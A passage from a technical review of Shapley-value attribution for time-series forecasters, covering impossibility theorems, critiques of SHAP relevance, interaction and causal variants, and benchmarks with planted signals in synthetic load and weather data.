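The loss-based values may need more passes than the output-based values for the same precision, because squaring the error creates new joint effects among the inputs. In a linear forecaster, any single pass gives the exact output-based values, but the loss-based values need a pass and its reverse. If the forecast contains two-way effects, squaring can turn them into effects of up to four inputs. A pass and its reverse then still give the exact output-based values, but not the exact loss-based values.

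Loss-based attribution takes more computation mostly because users usually average it over many forecasts, each of which needs its own runs. With 32 pairs, one window of the weather data takes 21,568 runs, and 256 windows take about 5.5 million. Averaging output-based values over the same windows would take as many runs, but a single output-based explanation is more often useful by itself.

The precision needed per forecast depends on whether the attributions are averaged with their signs or as absolute values. For a signed average, as in SAGE, one pair per window can be enough, because the random errors cancel across windows. They don't cancel in an average of absolute values. A cell whose true value is zero gets a small positive or negative estimate each time, and averaging the absolute values of those estimates makes it look as if the cell mattered. TempShap's "when" and "how much" profiles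 average absolute values, so they need enough passes for each window as well as enough windows. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the four most important variables were clear after a few dozen windows, but the sizes of their contributions kept drifting for much longer.

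## What has been proved about the limits of the attributions

More computing time reduces sampling error, but the proofs below show that even exact Shapley values can mislead. Most of these proofs take the forecast as the payoff, so each needs a separate check before it is applied to loss-based values.

### Same credit, opposite response

A positive attribution does not imply that raising the input would raise the forecast, though people often read it that way. Even for a linear forecaster, the credit is the coefficient times the input's distance from the baseline, so a negative coefficient gives positive credit to an input below its baseline. Thursday's cold raised the load forecast by 250 MW, but a higher temperature would presumably have lowered it. Dividing the credit by the distance recovers the coefficient of a linear forecaster, but this correction does not work for a nonlinear one.

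Take three forecasters with a single input, the latest load $y$. Its current value is 10 and its baseline is 0.

| Forecaster | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 10 | Credit to $y$ | Forecast at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $y$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| B: $1.5y$ up to 8, then $20-y$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| C: 8 up to 8, then $y$ | 8 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

A and B give the input the same credit but respond to an increase in opposite ways. A and C respond identically near 10 but give different credits.

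Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs always exist if the class of possible models is rich enough. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete (another name for efficient) and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the credit that its own function would get alone.

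Now suppose that someone wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the forecast responds to one input near its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". They see only the attributions. Call the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis the specificity, and the chance of correctly choosing the second the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then, whatever decision rule they use,

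$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip reaches this bound with 1/2 and 1/2, so the attributions have added nothing.

The theorem requires a continuous input and a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood. The model class must also contain functions that follow either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition.

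The proof generalises the table. It keeps the function fixed near the input's current value and changes it further away, where the baseline has weight. This changes the average forecast over the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the credit, which can be set to any number. Doing this for one function that rises near the current value and one that falls there gives two models with the same credit. By linearity, the construction extends to many inputs, because adding functions of the other inputs doesn't change the first input's credit. Any rule that uses only the credits must treat the two models alike. If it answers "rises" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the rising model and $1-p$ for the falling one.

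*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a related conflict between completeness and the rule that an input gets zero credit whenever small changes to it don't affect the forecast. A forecast can stay constant under small changes to today's inputs and still differ from the forecast at the baseline. The rule would then make every credit zero, but completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference between the two forecasts.

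The theorem does not cover conditional replacement when inputs depend on one another, because the method is then not linear in this sense. In the duplicated-input example, the forecaster was $x_1$ alone, so a linear method would give $x_2$ no credit, while conditional replacement gives it half. A similar construction would probably work for conditional replacement too, since its payoffs also average the model over distant values.

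Loss-based attribution is not linear in this sense either, because squaring the error mixes the inputs, but it fails in the same way. Forecasters A and B agree both with and without the input, so for any outcome $o$ both give it the loss-based credit $o^2 - (o-10)^2$. More generally, with a fixed baseline, both kinds of attribution depend only on the forecasts at combinations of observed and baseline values. Changing the forecasts between those points does not change any credit. TempShap's cell values have this limitation.

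### Does it matter for ordinary models?

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the credit can have the wrong sign even for very simple curves. This matters because the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained forecasters may be less extreme than B. One such curve is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, explained at $x = 1$. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the credit is $a/4 - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. The slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 1/2. For every $a$ between 1/2 and 4, the credit is therefore negative although the slope is positive. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it falls in that range about 31% of the time.

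They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used SHAP to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The predictions were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, the model's slope at the current input, sometimes did much better than SHAP on the tabular data but no better on images.

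The first of these tests is weaker evidence against the attributions than it appears, because its rule predicted a rise whenever the credit exceeded some threshold, without checking whether the input was above or below its baseline. The cold Thursday example shows that this rule can fail even for a linear model. The second test used only the size of the credit, so this objection doesn't apply to it. None of the models was a sequence forecaster.

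As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether a slightly higher load last night would raise tomorrow's forecast, we can change that number and run the forecaster again. Searching for any response over a range takes more runs, but we can bound the risk of missing it. Suppose the forecast can't change by more than 50 MW per degree, and we are looking for an effect of at least 20 MW within the next two degrees. If there is such an effect, the forecast must differ from its current value over at least 0.4 degrees of that range, so a random temperature in the range reveals some change with probability at least 0.2. Twenty random queries all miss it with probability at most 0.8²⁰, about 1%.

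The guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change with its inputs. When many inputs may change together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Searching all joint changes to 336 weather cells this way would be infeasible, but few practical questions require it.

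This gap between credits and behaviour also lets someone deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead, whichever payoff is used.

### Rankings that change with the model

SHAP with marginal replacement satisfies both requirements in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives computer-checked proofs. It shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs.

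Suppose two lags of a load series are almost identical, and two training runs produce equally accurate forecasters, one relying on the first lag and the other on the second. A faithful ranking puts whichever lag the forecaster relies on above the other, so it differs between the two forecasters. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so if it places one lag above the other, it is unfaithful to one of the forecasters. In the extreme case, a sparse linear method such as the lasso can drop one of the two lags, which makes the ratio of their credits infinite.

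This argument applies to both output-based and loss-based rankings, because it doesn't depend on what the credits measure. Reporting the lags as tied avoids the problem. So does explaining an ensemble of models instead of one, as the method DASH does, but the explanation then no longer describes any single member faithfully. Instability across training runs is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn which lag matters for electricity demand, but it isn't a defect for someone debugging the forecaster in use, because the two forecasters do work differently.

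### Irrelevant inputs with the larger credit

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) began a separate line of criticism. A set of inputs is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any of its inputs were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

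This example takes its numbers from a small regression tree in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), but the labels are invented. The tree forecasts how far tomorrow's demand will be above its usual level. On a working day it forecasts 1 GW. On any other day it forecasts 1.5 GW if the day is hot and −0.5 GW if it isn't. The two inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Tomorrow is a hot working day.

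| Inputs kept | Average forecast (GW) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| working day | 1 |
| hot | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

The working-day marker alone determines the forecast, so the heat is irrelevant. But the marker gets zero credit, because it raises the average forecast by 0.25 when it enters first and lowers it by 0.25 when it enters second. The heat gets 0.25, entirely because of what the tree would forecast on non-working days. Choosing between marginal and conditional replacement doesn't help, because the two agree when inputs are independent.

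Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs for such reversals. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one setting of the inputs. Across the 1.05 million pairs of a function and a setting, this happened in about 10%, and an irrelevant input received the most credit in only 0.16%. These functions are not a sample of trained models, so the figures show that reversals are easy to construct but don't measure how often they occur in forecasting.

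Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the argument from yes-or-no functions to examples with more input values and more than two classes. They also point out that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never involve irrelevant inputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe continuous regression models with the same problem and argue that the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP need reassessment.

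That goes too far. Under marginal replacement, an input the model never uses gets zero, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls uninformativeness. But the model does use the heat. Someone who knew only that tomorrow would be hot would rightly raise their estimate of the forecast from 0.75 to 1.25. The Shapley value averages such revisions, whereas relevance depends on which inputs guarantee the final number. These papers define "misleading" as disagreement with relevance, so part of their conclusion follows from the definition. The zero for the working-day marker is harder to defend because it hides two effects that cancel.

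### Repairing the payoff

*The Explanation Game* (2025) narrows the critics' earlier objection, attributing the flaws solely to the payoff and not to Shapley's rule. Létoffé and colleagues propose a payoff of 1 if the kept inputs guarantee a forecast within some tolerance of the model's actual forecast, and 0 otherwise. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.1 GW, the payoff is 1 whenever the marker is kept, so the marker gets all the credit and the heat gets none. They prove that under this payoff an input's credit is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

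The repair has serious drawbacks for numerical forecasters. The credits can't be negative, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. They can also hide differences in the size of the inputs' effects. In a linear forecaster whose inputs vary freely, a very small tolerance makes every input with a nonzero coefficient necessary. Only the full set then has a payoff of 1, so all these inputs get equal credit, whatever the size of their coefficients. A wider tolerance would restore some differences, but the user has to choose it. For some types of model, the credits are also harder to compute exactly than ordinary Shapley values.

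A milder payoff, which is easy to add to existing software, uses the share of cases in which the forecast stays within the tolerance. Across 112 cases from six decision trees, the ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified tool never did. But when the output is already yes or no, this payoff is equivalent to the original one, so the proved problems remain. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how to credit facts in a database for the answer to a query, offers other Shapley-derived scores as possible fixes.

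Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings on real data with those from nuSHAP, their tool for the stricter payoff. Their similarity score is 1 when the top-ranked inputs match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The score averaged 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers but only 0.05 on one of the larger tables and 0.0 on images of digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fits most of the datasets but not the iris one. The disagreement also doesn't show which ranking is more useful to a user.

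The published examples use output-based attribution, but the reversal can also occur with loss-based values. If the outcome in the example is $o$ and the payoff is the negative squared error of the average forecast, the marker gets 0.0625 for every $o$ and the heat gets $(o-1)/2$. The irrelevant heat therefore gets more credit than the marker, in absolute terms, whenever the forecast is off by more than 0.125 GW.

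### When lags multiply

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that the game-theoretic setup does not match what people use Shapley values for (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). They advise against using the values except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation, partly because a single number per input hides interactions between inputs.

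Suppose a forecaster multiplies two lags, $\hat y = ab$, with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and baselines of 0. Either lag alone gives 0 and both give 6, so each gets a credit of 3. A second forecaster, which computes $1.5a + b$, also forecasts 6 and gives each lag a credit of 3. But if $a$ drops to 0, the first forecast falls to 0 and the second only to 3. If $a$ doubles, the first rises to 12 and the second to 9.

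With general baselines $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the credit of $a$ in the product is

$$\phi_a = \frac{(a-\alpha)(b+\beta)}{2}.$$

The same value of $a$ can therefore raise one forecast and lower the next, depending on $b$. An analyst who looks only at the credits for $a$ would see them change even when $a$ stays the same.

In 2021 the same four researchers proposed Shapley residuals, which measure how much a single number leaves out. For input $a$, list every step in which one input joins a coalition. Steps where $a$ joins get the resulting change in payoff, and all other steps get zero. Then assign a new value to each coalition so that the steps between these values match the list as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. For the product forecaster the result is:

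| Step | Change due to $a$ | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none to $a$ | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| $b$ to both | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| none to $b$ | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| $a$ to both | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The fitted steps add up to 3, the Shapley value of $a$, along either route from the empty coalition to the full one. The residuals are what the Shapley value fails to capture. They are all zero for the additive forecaster, because $a$ adds 3 whichever inputs are already present. A large residual indicates that the credit is an average of very different effects. Its overall size doesn't show which other inputs are responsible, and computing it exactly again requires evaluating every coalition.

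Interaction indices instead give pairs of inputs their own credit. For two inputs, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

With more inputs, the interaction is the average of the same difference over coalitions of the other inputs. Subtracting half of each of its interactions from an input's Shapley value leaves the input's own effect. This distinguishes the product forecaster, whose interaction is 6 and own effects are both 0, from the additive one, whose interaction is 0 and own effects are both 3.

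The index still does not show effects that require three or more inputs together. In the air-conditioning example, demand rose by 1 GW only if Tuesday and Wednesday were both hot and Wednesday was a working day. The index gives each of the three pairs 1/2 GW, although no pair has any effect without the third input. Each input's own effect is −1/6 GW, although no input lowers the forecast. Another index, Shapley–Taylor, gives each pair 1/3 GW and each input alone zero, which is easier to read here. Triples could also be given their own credit, but with hundreds of cells there would be far too many triples to read.

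The problem affects both payoffs but is worse for loss-based attribution, because squared loss creates interactions even in a linear forecaster. In the earlier example with shifts of 6 and −2 and an outcome of 7, the interaction is $-2 \times 6 \times (-2) = 24$. The second input's credit of −20 is the sum of its effect alone, −32, and half the interaction, +12. The single number −20 does not show that the second input increases the loss much less when the first has already raised the forecast.

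### Causes of the forecast and causes in the world

Suppose a large factory shuts down for a day. The recorded load falls, and a forecaster that relies on the previous day's load predicts lower demand for the next day. Actual demand may be unchanged, or even higher if the factory makes up for lost production. The attribution correctly identifies the low load as the reason for the low forecast, but this doesn't imply that lowering the load one day lowers demand the next.

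Researchers disagree about how far attributions should take such relations in the world into account. Causal theory writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting the inputs in $S$ by intervention, in contrast to merely observing them. Both sides can use the payoff

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right],$$

but they disagree about what someone is setting. For Janzing and colleagues, it is the numbers that enter the model, so the formula reduces to marginal replacement. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, treat the intervention as a change to the temperature outside. That would affect the load, so the fill-in for the load has to change as well.

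The rules give different credits in a variant of the duplicated-input example. Suppose temperature completely determines load, the two are measured on scales that make them equal, and both are now 1 with a mean of 0. The table gives the credits to temperature and load, in that order.

| The forecaster uses | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| only load | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
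| only temperature | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

When the forecaster uses only load, setting the temperature to 1 raises the load and therefore the forecast, so causal Shapley values give temperature half the credit. Heskes and colleagues can separate this indirect effect from direct ones. When the forecaster uses only temperature, load gets no credit because setting the load does not change the temperature. Conditional replacement does not distinguish the two cases because observing a high load is evidence of heat in both. Asymmetric Shapley values that use conditional replacement and put the cause first would give temperature all the credit in both rows.

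Marginal replacement is still better for debugging, but causal Shapley values are better for finding out how a real change would eventually alter the forecast. They require a causal diagram of the inputs, and any error in the diagram carries over to the credits. Time order rules out some arrows, since Wednesday's load cannot have caused Tuesday's, but it doesn't reveal unrecorded common causes. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

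Even with a perfect diagram, causal Shapley values explain the forecast, not the demand. In the factory example, they would still credit the low load because the forecaster responds to it.

Loss-based attribution has the same limit, even though it uses the actual outcome, and it has another problem. The payoff holds the outcome fixed while the absent inputs take other values, but if the temperature had really been different, demand would have been different too. A positive loss-based value for temperature therefore means that knowing the temperature improved the forecast, not that the temperature affected demand.

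## Experiments where the right answer was planted

Proofs show that exact Shapley values can mislead in constructed cases, but they don't show how well the values work for trained models. Researchers can test this by generating data in which known inputs at known times drive the target, training a forecaster on them, and checking whether the attributions identify those inputs. This check isn't possible with real data, because nobody knows which past hours of which variables a trained forecaster relies on.

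These experiments score attributions against the planted inputs, which are the right answer about the data, but attributions describe the model, which may rely on other information. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a Python package for generating such test data, gives the usual defence that an accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else in the data is useful. The defence fails if the generator accidentally leaves another clue, such as a difference in overall variance between two classes. If the model uses that clue, a correct attribution would get a low score.

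### Right time, wrong variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built an early set of these tests, with 70 synthetic datasets, in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. They marked the class by adding a constant to a known set of cells in one class and subtracting it in the other. They tested classifiers, not forecasters, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy.

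Gradient-based saliency, which scores each cell by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it, often found the right time steps. But within those steps it gave high scores to almost every variable, informative or not. The tests also included a sampling estimator of Shapley values, and the results showed no clear differences between methods. The type of model mattered more, since an image network trained on the same data gave maps that separated the variables, while a convolutional network designed for sequences did not.

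Ismail and colleagues got much better saliency maps by scoring in two stages. They first masked each time step and recorded how much the map changed. They then did the same for each variable within the important time steps, and multiplied the two scores.

They also recognised that a model need not use every informative cell. If the constant is 1 and the background is independent noise with variance 1, averaging ten of the marked cells already classifies over 99% of examples correctly. A classifier could ignore the rest, and an attribution that left those cells out would describe the model correctly but miss part of the planted answer.

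### TempShap's planted signals

Zhao and colleagues made it harder for a forecaster to be accurate without using the planted steps. Their synthetic data have eight variables in two correlated blocks, with 24 past steps and 24 future ones. The values are independent from one time step to the next, so no other step carries the planted information. This also means the data lack the main difficulty of real series, which is that neighbouring hours resemble one another.

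In the first construction, one variable was predictive only at steps 8–11 of the input window and another only at steps 16–19, counting from 0 at the oldest, so the planted centres were 9.5 and 17.5. Zhao and colleagues trained a small recurrent network and computed TempShap's loss-based "when" profiles. The recovered centres were 9.7 and 17.0, and the two planted variables ranked first and second.

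Both errors are towards the middle of the window, as expected if a little credit were spread evenly over all 24 steps, since a flat profile has its centre at 11.5. Spreading 8% to 10% of the credit this way would account for both errors. Some of this evenly spread credit may be sampling noise, which doesn't cancel when absolute values are averaged.

In the second construction, one variable's influence shrinks by 15% with each step of the forecast horizon, in proportion to $0.85^h$. Zhao and colleagues report that the variable's "how much" profile tracked this decline. With a squared-error payoff, though, credit need not fall at the same rate as influence, so a falling profile shows that an influence fades but its slope doesn't measure how fast. By the scaling rule for linear forecasters, the credit is the shift in the forecast times a sum of two errors. If there is little noise in the target,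 both factors shrink with the influence and the credit falls by about 28% per step. If noise dominates, the second factor hardly changes and the credit falls by 15% per step.

In the third construction, four variables had influences in the ratio 1 : 0.7 : 0.5 : 0.3, all fading at the same rate. Their ranking settled at the first horizon step and stayed the same while the credits shrank. A ranking can therefore stay stable while influence falls steeply, and a single score per variable would not show the fall.

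### Checks against exact values

Errors in these tests can come from the forecaster, the payoff or the sampling. To isolate sampling error, Zhao and colleagues used a game with six time steps and two variables. It has 12 cells and so 4,096 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The target was the average of one variable at steps 2 and 3, plus noise, so the planted centre was step 2.5.

Exact Shapley values and permutation sampling both gave a centre of 2.54, so the error of 0.04 didn't come from sampling. ShapG, which considers only coalitions among related cells, gave 2.46, which is just as close to the planted centre of 2.50. But its ranking of the cells had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.91 for permutation sampling. Many cells have values near zero, so their order means little, but the example does show that a method can find the right centre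 without getting the cell values right.

A further check used DLinear, the linear forecaster, on the three real datasets. With the forecast as the payoff, the exact Shapley values can be calculated from the model's coefficients. Permutation sampling reproduced these values perfectly, as it had to, because a single random order is already exact for a linear forecaster. ShapG's correlations with the exact values ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The check can catch programming errors, but it is no evidence about nonlinear forecasters.

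### Each method does best on its own kind of signal

To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues narrowed the planted bands to three steps each, with centres at 9 and 17.

| Method | Unit that receives a score | First centre (planted: 9) | Second centre (planted: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap's permutation sampling | cell | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| ShapG on cells | cell | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| PAX-TS | cell | 9.4 | 15.2 |
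| GroupSegment-SHAP | block | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| ShapG on whole variables | variable | none | none |
| WindowSHAP | time window | none | none |

The last two methods fail by design, since neither scores a variable at a particular time.

GroupSegment-SHAP fails because its blocks don't fit these signals. Each planted variable probably shared credit with the correlated variables in its group. The data are independent from step to step, so they probably contain no shift in distribution at which to cut the time axis. The method's profiles were flat, and a flat profile gives exactly the second centre, 11.5.

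The test supports using cells more than it supports using Shapley values. PAX-TS, which is not a Shapley method, came close on the first signal and within two steps on the second. A simple control that shuffles one cell at a time also recovered both signals.

Kim and Park got the opposite ranking when they planted blocks. Their series had 12 variables in four groups and 100 time steps in five segments, and one or two blocks determined the target. They scored each method by dividing the number of planted cells it marked by the number of cells that were planted, marked or both. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.40, SequenceSHAP (which credits stretches of time) averaged 0.32, and KernelSHAP on single cells averaged 0.08.

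Kim and Park acknowledge that planting blocks may favour a method that looks for blocks. The computing budget probably added to this advantage, because they gave the methods the same number of model queries where they could, and 1,200 separate cells need far more queries than a few dozen blocks. Even the best score is modest. If a method marks as many cells as were planted, an overlap score of 0.40 means that about 57% of the marked cells are correct.

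Another test changed both the relevant group and the dependence between variables partway through the series. Recomputing the groups within each time segment raised the overlap from 0.53 to 0.54, a small gain compared with the variation between runs, and took 1.7 times as long.

### Two copies of one signal

Shapley values and one-at-a-time scores differ when inputs duplicate one another. Zhao and colleagues generated two equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that drives the target, and six variables of pure noise. They defined the pair's joint value as the rise in squared error when both copies are removed from the full set of inputs. Over ten runs, they calculated the share of this value that each method credited to the pair.

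| Correlation between the copies | Shapley values of cells | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

A small example explains the first row. Suppose both copies and the outcome equal 1, and the forecaster averages the copies, replacing any missing copy with a baseline of 0. If one copy is missing, the forecast is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. If both are missing, the squared error is 1. Leave-one-out credits each copy with 0.25, which leaves half of their joint value uncredited. Shapley's rule also counts the orders in which a copy enters first and reduces the error by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. Each copy then gets the average of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.5, so the pair gets the full 1.

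For imperfect copies, let a well-fitted linear forecaster give both the same weight $w$, and let each copy have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two have correlation $\rho$. Removing one copy raises the average squared error by $w^2\sigma^2$, and removing both raises it by $2w^2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$. The share that leave-one-out credits to the pair is therefore

$$\frac{2w^2\sigma^2}{2w^2\sigma^2(1+\rho)} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

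This predicts 51%, 56% and 83% for the three rows. The first and last are close to the measured values, but the middle one is too high, presumably because the trained network isn't linear.

How much credit leave-one-out misses depends on how the forecaster uses the copies. If it used only one copy, leave-one-out would credit that copy with the full joint value. If it took the larger of the two, removing either one from the small example would change nothing, so leave-one-out would give both zero.

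In the last row, the two methods' results vary too much between runs to compare. At a correlation of 0.20, each copy contains four times as much noise as signal, so the pair's joint value is probably small, and dividing by a small number makes the shares unstable.

### Whole variables as players

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the eight whole variables as players, so they could calculate exact Shapley values from all 256 coalitions. The pair now got 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points between runs. The split between the two copies was uneven and changed from run to run.

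Grouping changes totals only through joint effects of three or more players, so the jump to 347% must come from such effects among the cells.

Zhao and colleagues point to unrealistic inputs. Half of the 256 coalitions keep one copy and replace the other with its mean for all 24 steps. No training input had this pattern, since the copies always moved together, so the network's forecasts may be far off. When single cells are the players, random coalitions nearly always keep some cells from each copy, so such inputs are very rare.

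The copies' share can exceed 100% because efficiency fixes only the total over all players. In an invented example, the players are the two copies and one noise variable. The squared error is 0 when both copies are present, 7 when exactly one copy is present with the noise variable, because the network's forecast then goes badly wrong, and 1 otherwise. The joint value of the copies is therefore 1. The noise variable raises the error by 6 in the third of orderings where it enters second and has no effect in the rest, so its Shapley value is −2. All the values must add up to 1, so the copies share 3, or 300% of their joint value.

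A share of 347% is therefore a correct Shapley value for a game that includes the network's responses to impossible inputs. Reading it as the pair's contribution to accuracy in normal use would be a mistake.

### SHAPformer's synthetic load data

Hertel and colleagues built a more realistic test. Their generator draws a month, a starting weekday and hour, and a base load. It creates a daily load curve, flattens it on weekends and holidays, rescales it by a slowly drifting multiplier, and adds noise. The forecasters also receive two inputs unrelated to the load. They predict the second week of load from the first, with the other inputs given for both weeks.

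Hertel and colleagues computed the "true" explanation by running the standard permutation explainer on the generator instead of on a trained network. For each coalition, they redrew the absent inputs 1,000 times by the generator's rules and used the average of the resulting load curves as the payoff. They left an absent input unchanged if a kept input depended on it. For example, if last week's load was kept, they did not redraw last week's calendar values or multiplier, because these had shaped that load. This is a form of conditional replacement, so the "true" values describe the data and not any particular model.

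| Explanation method | Forecaster explained | Past load, hour and weekday | The two irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | close to the true values | near zero |
| Standard permutation explainer | ordinary Transformer | clearly off | near zero |
| The same with grouped inputs | ordinary Transformer | clearly off | above zero |
| Built-in importance scores | Temporal Fusion Transformer | clearly off | above zero |

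SHAPformer also reproduced the shapes of the effects. Its credit for the hour of day followed the half-sine curve of the generated loads. Weekends and holidays pulled the forecast towards the average, lowering it by day and raising it at night.

The exception was the month, whose importance SHAPformer clearly underestimated. Hertel and colleagues suggest that its influence was too small to learn, since the month changes the load by at most 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The training scheme may have contributed. Last week's load already reflects the month, so knowing the month helps mainly when the past load is hidden. Training hid each past day half the time, so if it did so independently for each day, all seven were hidden in only one example in 128. But the attribution treats the past load as one group before dividing its credit among the days, so half of the coalitions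 of groups contain no past load. SHAPformer would therefore have rarely been trained on the cases that determine the month's credit.

### Does the test show that SHAPformer is true to both?

Hertel and colleagues cite SHAPformer's agreement with the generator as support for their claim that it is true to both the data and the model. The agreement supports the claim about the data, but it cannot establish the claim about the model because the "true" values contain no information about what SHAPformer's network does.

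The comparison with the standard explainer is also hard to interpret, because both the network and the explanation method differ. Hertel and colleagues applied the standard explainer to a separate Transformer trained without hiding any inputs. This Transformer may have relied less on the past load and more on the calendar. Its forecasts were about as accurate as SHAPformer's, with errors of 0.059 and 0.060, but similar accuracy does not show that the two networks used the same inputs. The standard explainer also uses marginal replacement, so its values would probably differ from the conditional "true" values even if it described its own Transformer perfectly.

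SHAPformer can also run on complete inputs, so applying both methods to it would separate the effect of the method from that of the network. Changing one input at a time, with all the others present, would then show whether the credited inputs matter in normal use. Hertel and colleagues note that a model could learn different patterns from those in the generator, in which case a faithful explanation of the model would deviate from their "true" values.

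### Recent benchmarks for forecasters

*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) tests loss-based Shapley values on series whose values depend on earlier ones. In one simulation, each value depends on the previous value with coefficient 0.4 and on the value three steps back with coefficient −0.5, but not directly on the value two steps back. When a past value is absent, the method fills it in with the model's own one-step forecast. Lags 1 and 3 got the most credit for both a classical linear model and a recurrent network.

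This test is easier than it seems because an ordinary correlation plot would also pick out lags 1 and 3. The coefficients imply that the series has correlations of 0.42, −0.04 and −0.52 with its own values one, two and three steps back.

In a second simulation, Cardenas and colleagues kept these coefficients but also let past shocks influence the series. With the classical model, lag 2 now received a small credit. This is correct even though its coefficient in the generator is still zero, because rewriting the process in terms of past values alone gives coefficients of 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70 for the first three lags.

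Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a model forecasting from something other than the planted signal, in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. They did not test Shapley methods, but the problem would affect those equally. Their forecaster, IB-Forecast, selects a few stretches of the input and forecasts from those, together with each variable's average level, scale and a seasonal pattern. They planted either a short pulse or a longer ramp that affects the future. In a third version, they added a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same variable and counted it as a wrong answer.

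Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen planted cell ranks above a randomly chosen other cell, so random ranking would score 0.5 on average. PatchDecomp is a forecaster that adds up contributions from stretches of the input. Occlusion is an attribution method that masks one stretch at a time, and in this test it is applied to IB-Forecast.

| Planted signal | IB-Forecast's own selection | PatchDecomp's contributions | Occlusion |
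|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Pulse with a noisy copy | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Ramp | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute PatchDecomp's drop in the second row to its use of the copy. PatchDecomp's contributions add up exactly to its forecast, so the drop is not an error in the explanation. Using the copy may not be a mistake either, since two noisy readings of a signal often give a better estimate than one.

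IB-Forecast's score depended heavily on a training setting that penalises the use of input information. On the data with the copy, it scored between 0.09 and 0.36 with a weak penalty, because the model selected the copy, and between 0.85 and 0.88 with a stronger one. In both cases, the model's selection determined which stretches reached its forecast, so the score changed because the model used different evidence, not because the explanation became more accurate.

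Scores for the ramp are low for a related reason. The future depends only on how far the ramp rises, so a forecaster doesn't need all 24 of the cells that count as correct.

*Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) instead adds synthetic anomalies with a known explanation to real demand series, computes the attributions before and after, and scores only the change. This tests the attributions on realistic data without requiring a known explanation of the original series. However, in a nonlinear forecaster, an added anomaly can also change how the model uses the original values. The score would count the resulting change in their credit as an error, even though it is genuine.

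## Tests on real forecasters where the right answer is unknown

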